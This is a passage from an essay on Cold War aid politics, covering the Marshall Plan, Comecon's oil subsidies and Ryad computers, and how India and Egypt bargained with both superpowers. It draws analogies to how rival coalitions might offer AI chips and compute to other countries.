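Economists disagree about how much the Plan as a whole contributed to recovery. Early accounts treated it as a huge success. The British historian Alan Milward challenged them in 1984, arguing that the aid had only a small direct effect on growth and that the United States was unable to rebuild Europe as it had planned (Crafts 2011).

A rough calculation supports Milward on growth. The aid was roughly 2 per cent of the recipients' national income a year. If they had invested all of it, and every $4 of new capital had added $1 to annual output, the aid would have raised their annual growth by half a percentage point. Western Europe was growing several times faster than that. American officials also hoped for a European customs union with a strong OEEC at its centre, but Britain's resistance was enough to prevent it.

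The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen replied in 1993 that the conditions mattered more than the money. They argued that American pressure, and the cushion the aid provided, helped governments balance their budgets, stabilise their currencies and free their markets. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, a survey on the economic history site EH.Net, adds that a small amount of aid can matter a great deal if it removes a bottleneck. Imported raw materials, for example, may have sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing. The survey also reports that Eichengreen, in work with Marc Uzan, found that most such effects were probably temporary.

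The dispute is largely about what governments would have done without the conditions, which nobody can observe. Italy's central bank restricted credit and ended high inflation in the autumn of 1947, months before any Marshall aid arrived. Perhaps Italian leaders were trying to qualify for the aid, but they also had good reasons of their own to end inflation. If De Long and Eichengreen are right, a donor of AI could achieve a lot with a modest transfer and well-chosen conditions, provided the recipient's government is already partly inclined to meet them.

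### Whether it bought alignment

The United States used the aid as a threat most openly in Italy. In March 1948, a month before a parliamentary election, Marshall announced that Italy would get no help if its voters put the Communists in power. The Christian Democrats won with about 48 per cent of the vote. The joint list of Communists and Socialists took 31 per cent, down from about 40 per cent for the two parties combined in 1946. This result is consistent with the threat having worked, but the CIA was also secretly funding the Christian Democrats, the Catholic Church campaigned hard for them, and Communists had just seized power in Prague. No one can say how much the threat or any of these other factors affected the vote.

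Export controls are better evidence, because western European governments adopted them even though many disliked them. Their firms wanted to sell machinery to eastern Europe, which had long supplied western Europe with grain and timber. In 1949 the United States and its main partners agreed to set up CoCom, an informal committee in Paris that drew up lists of goods its members would not sell to communist states. Congress passed the Battle Act in 1951, under which any country that knowingly let embargoed goods through to the Soviet bloc would lose American military, economic and financial aid.

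The president could waive the aid cutoff for shipments of goods other than arms if it would damage American security. Harry Truman did so in 1952, after Denmark delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union. The partners knew that Washington needed them, which made the threat of a complete cutoff hard to believe. In 1954, when most of the economic aid had ended, CoCom's members heavily cut their lists of restricted exports at Britain's urging. This fits the prediction that bought alignment weakens when the payments stop. But Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended the year before, and both events would have made Europeans keener to trade with the Soviet bloc even if the aid had continued.

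Switzerland's case makes it harder to credit Marshall aid for Western Europe's export controls. Switzerland joined the OEEC but took no Marshall money, yet in 1951 it too agreed informally to limit its strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. It was under American pressure and had reason to worry about its own access to American goods. Its behaviour fits Hirschman's account of dependence better than the idea of aid as a payment for cooperation. Similarly, a government may join chip controls because it fears losing its own supply of American technology, whether or not it has received anything as a gift.

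The broader argument against the view that aid bought alignment is that most recipients already leaned towards the United States. The French and Italian prime ministers dropped their Communist ministers in May 1947, before Marshall made his offer. Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest lieutenants, claimed later that year that Washington had made their removal a condition of credits. Both countries were already receiving American aid and certainly wanted more, so the prospect of money may have had some influence. But both prime ministers also had serious domestic quarrels with the Communists, including over wages and strikes.

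The aid also did not turn neutral countries into allies. Sweden and Ireland took part in the Plan but stayed out of NATO, the military alliance that the United States and eleven other countries founded in 1949. Spain got nothing from the Plan, but in 1953 its dictator, Francisco Franco, let the United States build military bases there in return for separate aid. The Spanish deal looks much more like the trade in the aid-for-policy models, since a ruler who answered to few people made a specific concession for a price.

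Washington offered the Plan to nearly all of western Europe at once, so there is no good comparison group, and Spain is too unusual to serve as one. Historians can trace individual decisions in the archives and learn what leaders thought they were getting, but they cannot estimate from a single case how much alignment a dollar of aid usually buys.

The Plan is also a poor test of competition between donors, because only the United States made western Europe a serious offer. The nearest thing to a rival offer was the 180,000 tons of wheat that Moscow had delivered to France by June 1947. According to a Russian historian cited by Cox and Kennedy-Pipe, Stalin was so short of funds that he sometimes asked the Chinese Communist Party to contribute to the international movement. Western European governments could not credibly threaten to take a better deal from Moscow. Their warnings that without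 help their economies might collapse and their Communists might win gave them some leverage, because Washington already believed this. A government that says today that without American help it will have to run its ministries on Chinese models is making a similar argument, except that China has a product to offer.

### The offer to Moscow and the division of Europe

The escalation began with Marshall's speech of 5 June 1947, which made an offer formally open to everyone, including the Soviet Union. The Soviet documents that Parrish and Narinsky examine show that Moscow took him seriously at first. Varga argued that the United States had to lend abroad to avoid a slump at home, which implied that the Soviet Union might get credits without harsh terms. Nikolai Novikov, the ambassador in Washington, warned that the Americans wanted to build an anti-Soviet bloc, but still recommended going to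 the talks. On 22 June the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, encouraged the Polish, Czechoslovak and Yugoslav governments to ask to take part in the programme. He then went to Paris with a delegation of more than a hundred people.

The talks failed over the joint plan. Molotov wanted each country to list its own needs and the group to send the total to Washington. The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, insisted on a common body that would examine each country's resources and coordinate the programme. Soviet leaders feared that such a body would pull eastern Europe's trade back towards the west. On 30 June Soviet intelligence told Molotov that American and British officials in London had already agreed on the main points. They would treat Germany as the key to recovery and oppose giving the Soviet Union reparations from current German production. Molotov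 walked out on 2 July.

Moscow then gave the eastern European Communist leaders three different instructions in three days. On 5 July it told them to attend the next conference, denounce the plan and leave with as many other delegations as they could. On the night of 6 July it asked them to delay their replies. A day later it told them to refuse.

By then the Czechoslovak government, a coalition that included several non-Communist parties, had publicly accepted. Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow and met them on 9 July. According to the minutes, published by Kaplan and Mastný, he called the matter "a question of friendship" and told them that going to Paris would help to isolate the Soviet Union. They cancelled their attendance. Poland's foreign minister had told the American ambassador on 7 July that he was certain his country would attend, but two days later he announced, apologetically,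 that it would not.

In September nine Communist parties met in Poland and created the Cominform, through which Moscow could coordinate them. Zhdanov told the delegates that the world had divided into two camps. Parrish found that the early drafts of the speech lacked this phrase, which suggests that Soviet leaders were still working out their response to the Plan as late as September. Violent strikes meant to disrupt the Plan followed in France and Italy, but they pushed both governments closer to Washington.

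The Czechoslovak Communists took full control in February 1948. The shock helped supporters of the Plan get it through Congress in early April, so the Soviet reaction to the offer helped secure its funding. In June the western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany, which now belonged to the recovery programme. Soviet forces responded by blocking the roads and railways to West Berlin, and the British and Americans supplied the city by air until the blockade ended in May 1949. By then Moscow had founded Comecon, and NATO had also been formed.

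### Whether Washington wanted a refusal

Cox and Kennedy-Pipe argue, with good evidence, that American officials framed the offer so that Moscow would turn it down. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, wrote that this was the intention. At a meeting on 28 May, a week before Marshall's speech, officials decided that eastern European countries could take part only if they turned their economies away from the Soviet Union. Bevin told the British cabinet afterwards that it was "far better to have them definitely out than half-heartedly in". Cox and Kennedy-Pipe conclude that the division of Europe was possibly the outcome Stalin least wanted, and that a more flexible offer might have slowed the Communist takeovers in the east.

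Parrish and Narinsky confirm much of the story about western motives. Bevin and Bidault both told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviet Union would refuse. Parrish nevertheless sees both sides' policies as mainly defensive. Each side thought its position in Europe was slipping, acted to protect it, and took the other's move for an attack. This is very close to Jervis's security dilemma. Narinsky puts more weight on Soviet mistakes. Molotov's instructions ruled out any review of national resources, which made agreement impossible, and Narinsky calls the walkout a serious blunder. Molotov could have stayed and tried to obstruct the Plan from within. Charles Kindleberger, who worked on the Plan in Washington, later recalled a fear there that the Soviet bear might "hug the Marshall Plan to death".

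Cox and Kennedy-Pipe's critics mostly attack the claim that events could have turned out differently. Trachtenberg (2005), in *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy*, points out that Stalin was willing to cooperate only if the aid came without conditions, and that rivals do not usually give each other such aid. In this view, American policy was mainly about western Europe, and the Plan was one step in a process that took years. Trachtenberg even regards the division of the continent as a solution, because it gave the two superpowers a way to coexist.

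Bischof (2005), in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?*, objects that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe neglect Germany, where the former allies had been drifting towards partition since 1945. Bischof also notes that Stalin was already tightening his grip on Hungary in May and June 1947, while American officials were still designing the Plan. A more generous offer in July could not have changed his actions in May.

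The evidence that western leaders wanted Moscow to stay out is strong, since much of it comes from what they told each other at the time. The case that a better offer would have saved eastern Europe is much weaker, because Stalin would not have accepted conditions that loosened his control there and Congress would not have paid for a plan without them. But the Plan seems to have affected the timing and severity of the break. In the spring of 1947 Stalin still spoke of compromise over Germany, and by 9 July he was telling the Czechoslovaks that the West was trying to isolate him. Russia Matters' *Divide and Invest*, which summarises a review of Benn Steil's history of the Plan, credits the Plan with great success but likewise finds that it made Cold War tensions worse, partly by reviving fears of German power.

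Stalin's change of policy fits Copeland's theory about the expectation of lasting exclusion. Even an invitation can create that expectation if its terms would require the rival to give up something it regards as vital. The strength of the parallel with AI therefore depends on what Beijing regards as vital. Stalin saw eastern Europe as a military buffer against another invasion, and Chinese leaders probably do not feel as strongly about who supplies Kazakhstan's data centres.

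Countries between the two powers had less freedom to deal with both in 1947 than they have now. Czechoslovakia wanted American credits as well as its alliance with Moscow, but it lost that choice within a week because Stalin could give orders to the Communists who led its government. Neither China nor the United States has that kind of control over Kazakhstan's government, though the United States can deny the country chips.

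## Comecon and Soviet subsidies, 1949 to 1991

The eastern European governments that turned down Marshall aid on Moscow's orders soon joined the Soviet Union in Comecon, which began work in January 1949. From the 1970s the Soviet Union gave most of them large economic benefits by selling them oil far below the world price and accepting machinery in return that would have sold poorly in the West. It is hard to tell how much these benefits helped hold the bloc together, because the Soviet army was also keeping the same countries in it.

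### How the trade worked

Comecon had little authority. As Müller and Jajeśniak-Quast (2017) explain in *Comecon revisited*, its members had to agree unanimously, and even then a resolution bound nobody until national governments approved it. Governments did their real bargaining in pairs. Soviet and Polish negotiators, for example, agreed each year how much oil Poland would get and how many ships and railway wagons it would send back. They tried to balance the two, because a surplus was hard to spend. They kept accounts in the "transferable rouble", which was barely a currency. Poland could not use a surplus from trade with Hungary to buy Czechoslovak goods unless Czechoslovak planners had already agreed to deliver them.

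The negotiators also needed prices, and they could not use domestic ones because each government set its own for political reasons. Comecon's experts spent years looking for a socialist basis for prices and never found one. Instead, from 1958, the members used past world prices, averaged over several years and fixed for each five-year plan. In 1975, after the first oil shock, the Soviet Union pushed through a rule that suited it better, under which prices changed every year based on the average world price of the previous five years.

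Suppose the world price of a tonne of oil has been $20 for years, then jumps to $60 and stays there. The Comecon price would take five years to reach $60.

| Year after the jump | World price | Comecon price | Saving per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| Second | $60 | $28 | $32 |
| Third | $60 | $36 | $24 |
| Fourth | $60 | $44 | $16 |
| Fifth | $60 | $52 | $8 |
| Sixth | $60 | $60 | $0 |

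A country that buys a million tonnes a year saves $120 million in all. It may also gain from the prices of its exports. In the second year it owes $28 million for its oil and pays with machines that the negotiators have priced at $28 million. If Western buyers would have paid only $21 million for them, the Soviet Union has traded oil worth $60 million for machines worth $21 million. The implicit subsidy is $39 million, of which $32 million comes from cheap oil and $7 million from overpriced machines.

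The real gap was sometimes wider. Crane (1988) reports in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe* that Comecon's oil price was about 18 roubles a tonne in 1974, when the world price was about 61, and 95 roubles in 1981, when the world price was 193. The recipients may not have felt grateful, because their price was still rising steeply. By the early 1980s they were shipping almost 50 per cent more goods than in 1975 for the same quantity of Soviet imports. Each side could therefore believe that the other was getting the better deal, much as Morgenthau expected of tacit bargains.

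The formula could also raise the price of Soviet oil above the world price, as it did for a time after world oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, measured at the official exchange rate. An AI contract on these terms would be bad for the recipient, because the price of computing usually falls.

### Whether Moscow was paying for loyalty

The best-known estimates of the subsidy come from the economists Jan Vanous and Michael Marrese. Their *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* (1982) puts it at an average of $5.8 billion a year for 1974 to 1978 and $21.7 billion for 1980, spread over six countries. They illustrate it with Polish trade in 1980, when Poland paid 52 per cent less for Soviet crude oil than for oil from the West, and charged the Soviet Union 149 per cent more for fishing trawlers than it charged Western customers.

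Vanous and Marrese thought Moscow was buying the allegiance of the ruling Communist parties. In return it got forward bases, a buffer against western Europe and votes in international bodies, and it needed fewer troops of its own. They did not think eastern Europeans benefited overall, since an independent eastern Europe would probably have been far more productive. In that respect their account matches the aid-for-policy models.

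Critics first disputed the size of the subsidy, which depends heavily on how much worse eastern European machines were than Western ones. Nobody could measure that well, and the economist Kazimierz Poznanski argued that Marrese and Vanous had undervalued the machines. Crane repeats a check by another economist, Raimund Dietz, who found that their figures implied the Soviet Union would have gained more from rising world prices in its trade with eastern Europe, had that trade been at world prices, than it did in its trade with the West. That is implausible, since oil and gas made up a larger share of Soviet sales to the West. Crane therefore treats their estimates as an upper limit. Marrese and Vanous's own later figure for 1980 was also lower, at about $15 billion in 1984 dollars.

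The argument about motive matters more for AI. Franklyn Holzman, and later Brada (1988) in *Interpreting the Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe*, argued that the price gap could arise without anyone paying for loyalty. Countries that trade mainly with each other form their own prices. Comecon had plenty of energy and little modern machinery, so energy was cheap there compared with machines. This hurt members that sold energy and helped those that sold machines. Brada found similar hidden transfers within the European Community, which few people would call payments for loyalty. They were worth $249 a head to Denmark and about $8 to Belgium.

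Crane tested this idea by checking whether each country's resources predicted its subsidy, and they did fairly well. But the test cannot rule out that the subsidies were payment for loyalty. Romania, for instance, was the least obedient member and also had a lot of its own oil, so either fact could explain why it received very little.

The timing of Soviet help is a better test of the explanations. If the price subsidy was a payment for loyalty, Moscow should have raised it sharply for Poland in 1980 and 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule. Crane points out that Poland's subsidy rose no faster than those of calmer neighbours, then fell by about $600 million in 1982. The Soviet Union did extend more credit during crises, shipping more goods to Hungary and Poland in 1957, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980 and 1981, and accepting less in return.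 So it did pay to steady governments in trouble, but mostly through loans and extra deliveries. Crane explains the cheap oil as an attempt to soften the price shock before it caused unrest.

### Why the subsidy gave Moscow little leverage

In *Satellites and Commissars* (1996), the political scientist Randall Stone studied this trade using archives in Moscow, Warsaw and Prague and interviews with former officials. He argues that the Soviet Union wasted the leverage its subsidy provided. Soviet officials rarely tied the subsidy to important political demands or checked whether the other governments kept their promises. They tried many times to cut the subsidy and make the bloc more efficient, but the smaller members evaded Soviet plans for integration because they profited from the gap between Comecon and Western prices.

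A factory that made one good machine and one poor one could sell the good one in West Germany for hard currency and send the poor one to the Soviet Union, where negotiators struggled to price the difference in quality. Governments also paid managers bonuses for exporting to the West. Agreements to specialise depended on partners doing what they had promised. According to Crane, Hungary agreed to make large buses and East Germany small ones, but the East Germans did not deliver and Hungary had to start making small buses again.

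Moscow could have threatened to cut off a client's oil, but it feared that a cut would bring down the client's government. Suppose Moscow would gain 3 units from a cut and lose 50 if the government fell. If the cut makes that fall 2 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is 1, and Moscow gains by going ahead. At 10 points, the expected loss is 5, and Moscow does better to keep supplying the oil. Because a cut is more likely to topple a shaky government than a stable one, the shaky government is safer from cuts and can ignore demands that a stable neighbour has to take seriously.

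The Soviet Union did cut its oil exports in 1982, and the cuts fit this reasoning. Deliveries fell by 10 per cent to Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary, but by only 1 per cent to Poland. The head of East Germany's planning commission had complained about reduced supplies the year before. His Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Baibakov, answered that he had to think of Poland, where a cut would be "unbearable for socialism".

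A donor of AI could face the same problem with a close ally whose hospitals and tax offices run on the donor's cloud services. The United States is less likely to face it in Kazakhstan. A crisis there would hurt the United States much less than a crisis in Warsaw would have hurt Moscow, so American threats should be easier to believe.

### Romania's refusal to specialise

Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, wanted Comecon's members to stop building the same industries, and in November 1962 he called for a common planning body. Specialisation would have let each factory produce for the whole bloc, which could have lowered costs. But it also required deciding which country would make what, and Romania's leaders feared that theirs would end up growing food for its richer neighbours. Cătănuş explains in *Romanian-Soviet Disputes within COMECON and Their Impact on Romania's Foreign Policy (I)*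 that Romania's leaders saw industry as the basis for a stable regime that could withstand Soviet pressure. They were already expanding their steel industry rapidly, and Soviet officials wanted them to slow down.

Their suspicion was reasonable. Comecon had no trustworthy prices, so nobody could prove that a division of labour good for the bloc was also good for Romania. Erik Radisch, in a chapter of Müller and Jajeśniak-Quast's book, cites an East German document according to which Romania and Bulgaria would have to grow much faster than East Germany to catch up, and adds that this was not in East Germany's interest.

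Romania opposed the plan by citing Comecon's own principles. In the record of a meeting on 3 April 1963, published by the Wilson Center, a Romanian speaker insisted that joining Comecon's industrial unions was "absolutely voluntary" and that Romania would enter only those that benefited it. Khrushchev considered going ahead with the willing members, but dropped the common plan that year. The extent of Romania's victory is uncertain, because historians disagree about how serious Khrushchev had been, and Hungary also had objections.

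Romania could refuse partly because it had alternatives. It produced its own oil, and Soviet troops had left in 1958. The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China also gave it room to manoeuvre, because Moscow did not want to push another Communist party towards Beijing. China did not have to outbid the Soviet Union to have this effect. In May 1963 Romania's foreign minister explained the dispute over Comecon to the Chinese ambassador, and in April 1964 the party publicly declared its independent position. *România și schisma sovieto-chineză, VII Plenara din 15-22 aprilie 1964*, a study of the meeting that adopted the declaration, describes the Soviet-Chinese conflict as a window of opportunity.

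The refusal reduced the support Romania received from the Soviet Union. Marrese and Vanous estimate that Romania got only about 2 per cent of the subsidy between 1970 and 1984, and it had to pay world prices in hard currency for Soviet oil. Brada calls it a "shirker", a member that enjoyed the common benefits of the organisation while moving its own trade towards the West. Romania never left Comecon, and Brada thinks the Soviet Union would have stopped it. As late as July 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Romania Refuses to Join Trade Plan for Comecon* that Romania alone had rejected a plan for a common market.

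### Ryad, the bloc's shared computers

Comecon also tried to build a common computer industry, which makes it the closest precedent for a bloc based on shared computing. In 1969 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the Soviet Union in designing a single family of computers, the Unified System (ES EVM in its Russian initials), also known as Ryad ("series"). Romania and Cuba joined in 1973.

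The Soviet Union needed its partners because its own technical base was weak. According to an early CIA memorandum, it persuaded the five original partners to play down their own computer plans. A second motive, according to a declassified American report held by the National Security Archive, was to make eastern Europe less reliant on Western computers.

The members divided up computer production. JPRS's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology*, an American government translation of Soviet material, lists Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany as each building one of the first models alone. Bulgaria and Poland each built one with the Soviet Union, which built the ES-1050 alone. Bulgaria also specialised in disk drives, which it sold throughout the bloc. Bulgaria had lived mainly from farming before the war, and specialisation gave it a modern industry and a guaranteed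 market, the reverse of what Romania feared.

The planners based the design on IBM's System/360, an American family of compatible computers that went on the market in the mid-1960s. Some Soviet computer scientists wanted to develop their own design, but the Moscow institute then leading the project had already praised the IBM series in a 1966 report, according to the history site computer-museum.ru. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) explains that copying IBM's design removed much of the risk, because IBM had shown that it worked for a wide range of tasks and a great deal of technical information and software was available.

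The results were uneven. East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on the ES-1020 failed. The early CIA memorandum attributed a delay of at least three years to poor components and weak coordination. Customers also had trouble getting repairs and software support. Even so, the members eventually built more than 15,000 machines. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a leading computing journal, called the family backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance.

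The CIA estimated that these computers were about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It expected the bloc in the late 1980s to be using the equivalent of Western models from the early 1970s. The forecast came from a rival's intelligence service, but there was good reason to expect the lag to grow, because engineers can't copy a machine until it exists and IBM's machines were becoming harder to copy.

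Ryad gave its members a reason to stay in the bloc, because the Soviet Union bought equipment that few others wanted. But the link to IBM's design made it easier to switch to Western machines later, at least where the copy was good enough to run the same programs. A government that builds its services on the rival coalition's open-weight models today would be in a similar position.

The comparison with AI is limited because the Soviet Union, though it led Comecon, was not the world leader in computing, and some of its clients made better equipment. The United States and China can each offer most countries AI they could not build themselves, so both should find it easier to attract partners than the Soviet Union did, and harder to learn from them. Crane notes that Comecon's sharing rules also gave inventors little incentive, since members were supposed to hand over designs free of charge.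 Commercial licences later became more common within the bloc.

### Borrowing from the West

Members could trade with the West and borrow from it without leaving the bloc. In the 1970s, as relations between the superpowers improved, Poland and Romania in particular borrowed from Western banks to buy Western machinery. They hoped to repay the loans by exporting what the machines made. The West's share of Comecon's imports rose from 26 per cent in 1970 to 36 per cent in 1975.

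Western governments helped finance the Eastern bloc, mainly to win orders for their own firms. *Economic Cost and Benefits of Subsidizing Western Credits to the East* (Kohler 1985) describes the cheap loans and repayment guarantees they offered. The Heritage Foundation's *A New Strategy for East-West Trade* claimed that government-backed lending to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, from 1971 to 1980 exceeded the whole Marshall Plan, even after adjusting for inflation. Heritage, a conservative American think tank, was arguing against such loans, so its comparison needs some caution.

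The exports fell short of expectations and interest rates rose. By 1982 new credit had disappeared, Poland and Romania were asking to reschedule their debts, and East Germany and Hungary had narrowly avoided doing the same. Moscow paid part of the bill. Vanous and Marrese count $10.1 billion in Soviet help to Poland in 1980 and 1981, including trade subsidies and loans that Poland was supposed to repay.

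Hedging inside the bloc therefore brought in machinery and raised Soviet spending, but it gave the bloc's members little political freedom. Poland's debts to Western banks did not stop its government from imposing martial law in December 1981. Moscow had reasons to tolerate the borrowing, since Western credit met needs that Moscow would otherwise have had to meet, and it was buying grain and technology from the West too. A patron may let a client do a lot of business with a rival if it is confident that the client cannot defect. American officials seem less confident about the members of Pax Silica, which may be why they object even to a seat in WAICO.

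### Subsidy or force

Eastern European governments obeyed the Soviet Union before it subsidized them. According to Müller and Jajeśniak-Quast, the Soviet Union took about $14 billion from six eastern European countries in the first decade after the war. The governments of those countries probably followed Soviet orders more closely then than at any later time. Brada argues that the main act of coercion was putting Communist parties in power. After that, the Soviet Union needed less force because the parties had interests in common with it.

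The Soviet Union used force when a ruling party lost control or changed course. In November 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops overthrew it. Hungary received the extra goods and credit afterwards. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and several allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end a programme of political reform. Czechoslovakia had been one of the main beneficiaries of Comecon's prices, but its leaders had evidently not followed the Soviet line as a result. After two invasions, every government in the region had reason to obey the Soviet Union, whether or not it received cheap oil.

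Bulgaria and Romania come closest to a fair comparison, since neither hosted Soviet troops after 1958. Bulgaria stayed loyal and received generous terms, including permission to resell Soviet oil to the West for hard currency. Those sales helped it go from the bloc's most indebted member in 1975 to a net creditor in 1984. Romania defied Moscow and received little. This is consistent with subsidies buying loyalty, but Bulgaria also had old ties to Russia and little oil, and Moscow may have been rewarding a government that was already loyal.

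Changes over time suggest more clearly that force held Comecon together. Marrese and Vanous estimated that the total subsidy fell by about a third between 1981 and 1983, yet no member left. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the Communist governments, and most of them fell within months. Neither AI coalition has this kind of force behind it, so Comecon's forty-two years are poor evidence that Pax Silica or WAICO could last as long.

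In January 1991 Comecon's members began trading with each other in hard currency, and in June they agreed to dissolve the organization. Rodrik's *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe* attributes a large part of the region's fall in output to the loss of Soviet markets and cheap imports. Forty years of dependence had made the break painful, but the new governments still wanted to leave and turned to western Europe.

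## How non-aligned states bargained with both sides

Moscow let Comecon's members borrow from Western banks but did not let them leave. Governments outside both blocs had more room to bargain, and several took aid from both superpowers for decades. In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met in Bandung, Indonesia, to discuss colonialism and economic cooperation. Some were aligned, including China and American allies such as Pakistan and Turkey. In September 1961, 25 governments founded the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade on the stricter principle that members should stay out of the superpowers' military alliances.

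The movement passed resolutions, but it had no money to lend. Its members struck their own deals, often in competition with each other. Senior Indian officials visiting Moscow described what they were doing as "diversifying dependence", a phrase the historian David Engerman quotes in an interview with Walker (2018), *Development Politics and India's Cold War Triangle*. India, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Cuba all attended the Belgrade meeting and dealt with both superpowers, with very different results.

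### India's steel plants

India's planners wanted state-owned heavy industry, above all steel. The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee's *Thirty-Third Report* (1959), a critical review by members of India's lower house, describes how India secured three steel plants. India first sought finance from the United States and Britain but failed to get it. In 1953 it signed with the West German firms Krupp and Demag for a plant at Rourkela. The Soviet Union agreed in February 1955 to build another at Bhilai, and a group of British firms signed for a third, at Durgapur, in October 1956.

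Britain made its offer after the Soviet one, apparently in part because of competition. Some of the British interest was older, since British firms had already discussed a private steel plant with the Indian company Birla in 1954. Khrushchev calculated that Soviet aid had "catalyzed" 70 per cent of what India received from the West, according to Raghavan, Bhagavan and colleagues (2018), in *Roundtable Review, Vol. XX, No. 12*, a set of reviews of Engerman's book *The Price of Aid*. A newspaper report of January 1958, *West's Aid To India In Critical Year*, put the Western share of foreign aid to India's second five-year plan at about two-thirds and the Eastern share at about two-ninths. On those figures, Khrushchev's claim implies that each $1 of Soviet aid drew in about $2 from the West. He had reason to exaggerate, and nobody can observe what the West would have given without Soviet aid.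 The reviewers agree, however, that Washington became much more interested in India after Moscow started investing there.

India was to repay the Soviet credit for Bhilai in twelve annual instalments at 2.5 per cent interest. When India ran short of foreign currency, both sides eased their terms. The Parliament of India's *Oral Answers* (1958) record that Moscow added the cost of training Indian engineers to the credit, while West Germany let India postpone its payments for Rourkela by three years. Rivalry may have encouraged this, though creditors also give extra time to customers who can't pay.

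India's Soviet-built steel plant at Bhilai proved more useful than the more advanced German-built plant at Rourkela. *Forging the Indian Steel Industry* (2024) explains that Krupp's group installed the latest equipment, some of it hardly tested, while Soviet engineers reused designs from the 1930s. The Germans started their blast furnace a day before the Soviets did, but they had no facilities ready to process the iron, and parts of the plant were damaged. Rourkela eventually made steel more efficiently than Bhilai. But Indian engineers found Bhilai much easier to expand, partly because the Soviets had taught them nearly everything about it, whereas the German companies feared losing their intellectual property. India had to bring German engineers back to enlarge Rourkela, which ran a deficit until 1974. A government faces a similar choice between an excellent closed AI model and a slightly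 worse one that its own engineers can modify.

### Bokaro

India sought American aid for a fourth large steel plant, at Bokaro. Time's *Foreign Aid* reported that the plan called for a first loan of $512 million and another $379 million later, which would have made it the largest single American aid project anywhere. President Kennedy supported it, but many in Congress disliked paying for a state-owned steelworks, and in August 1963 a clause in the foreign aid bill threatened to exclude Bokaro for a year.

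India withdrew its request. According to the Parliament of India's *Oral Answers* (1963), the steel minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, told members on 11 September that he wanted to spare both governments further embarrassment. When members repeatedly asked whether Moscow had stepped in, he replied that no country had made a specific offer. Less than eight months later, he told parliament that the Soviet Union would finance the first stage on the same credit terms as Bhilai (Parliament of India, 1964).

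India and the Soviet Union signed the credit agreement on 25 January 1965. The Parliament of India's *Oral Answers* (1965) give the credit as up to 190 million roubles, about $211 million at the official rate, at 2.5 per cent interest over twelve instalments. If India had drawn it all at once and begun repaying a year later, the interest would have been about 31 million roubles, against 74 million at a commercial rate of 6 per cent. But American development loans in the early 1960s often charged less than 1 per cent over forty years, so the interest rate was not the main attraction. India could repay Moscow in goods and save its dollars. *Forging the Indian Steel Industry* also reports that the Soviet design for the steel plant needed $200 million of imports, while US Steel's needed $512 million.

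So competition gave India a second chance at a project that the US Congress would not fund. The interest rate was no lower than the one India had paid for Bhilai ten years before, though Indian factories would supply much more of the equipment. An Indian consulting firm, Dastur, had already designed the plant, and members of parliament suspected that Soviet pressure had pushed the firm aside. One complained that the Soviets had "no trust in Indian engineers" (Parliament of India, 1965).

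### Wheat by the month

India had far less leverage over food. It had bought surplus American grain for rupees under Public Law 480 since the 1950s and had come to rely on it. After the monsoon failed in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson stopped making long agreements and released grain in small amounts, which officials called keeping India on a "short tether". He wanted India to invest more in farming, and its criticism of the war in Vietnam annoyed him. In February 1966 he told his agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, that any agreement must not be "a one-way deal", according to a recording in the Miller Center's *No "One-Way Deal"*.

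The White House announced in March 1966 that it would spend $1 billion on food for India over eighteen months (American Presidency Project, 1966). That year the United States shipped about 9 million tons, and other countries sent about 2 million. Johnson then made other donors contribute too. In the 1967 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Walt Rostow counted $97.6 million of matching aid from other donors, about half the target, and passed on a recommendation to release half of the 3 million tons on offer.

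Johnson got some of what he wanted. India put more money into agriculture, and in June 1966 it devalued the rupee, as the United States and the World Bank had urged. But Subramaniam, then food minister, had already favoured the farm reforms. He even discussed with an American official how to present India's shortage so that Washington would act in time, according to the official's account in The Globalist's *Dealing With Monsoon Failure*. India still did not support the war in Vietnam. Johnson's pressure worked where an Indian minister already partly agreed with him, as Marshall Plan conditions may have done in Europe. It also left India's leaders determined to grow their own wheat. A donor of AI could release chips or cloud access in the same short instalments.

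### Egypt and the Aswan Dam

In September 1955 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, bought Soviet-bloc weapons through Czechoslovakia. Three months later the United States and Britain offered Egypt nearly $70 million, according to *This Day in US Military History*, towards a high dam at Aswan on the Nile. The World Bank was ready to lend another $200 million. Nasser objected to the financial conditions and let the talks drag on, while rumors spread that Moscow would offer better terms. Time's *Foreign Relations* (1956) reported that the State Department feared the Soviet foreign minister, then visiting Cairo, might offer $1.3 billion, roughly half of Egypt's gross national product.

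On 19 July 1956 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles withdrew the American offer to help fund Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Britain withdrew its own. Dulles doubted that Egypt could afford its share. Congress was hostile to the project, and Nasser had irritated Washington by recognising communist China and dealing with Moscow. A week later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose owners were largely British and French shareholders, and said the canal's tolls would pay for the dam.

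Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in late October. The United States opposed the invasion, partly by refusing to support the falling pound, and the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. British and French troops left by the end of the year, and Israeli forces left in early 1957.

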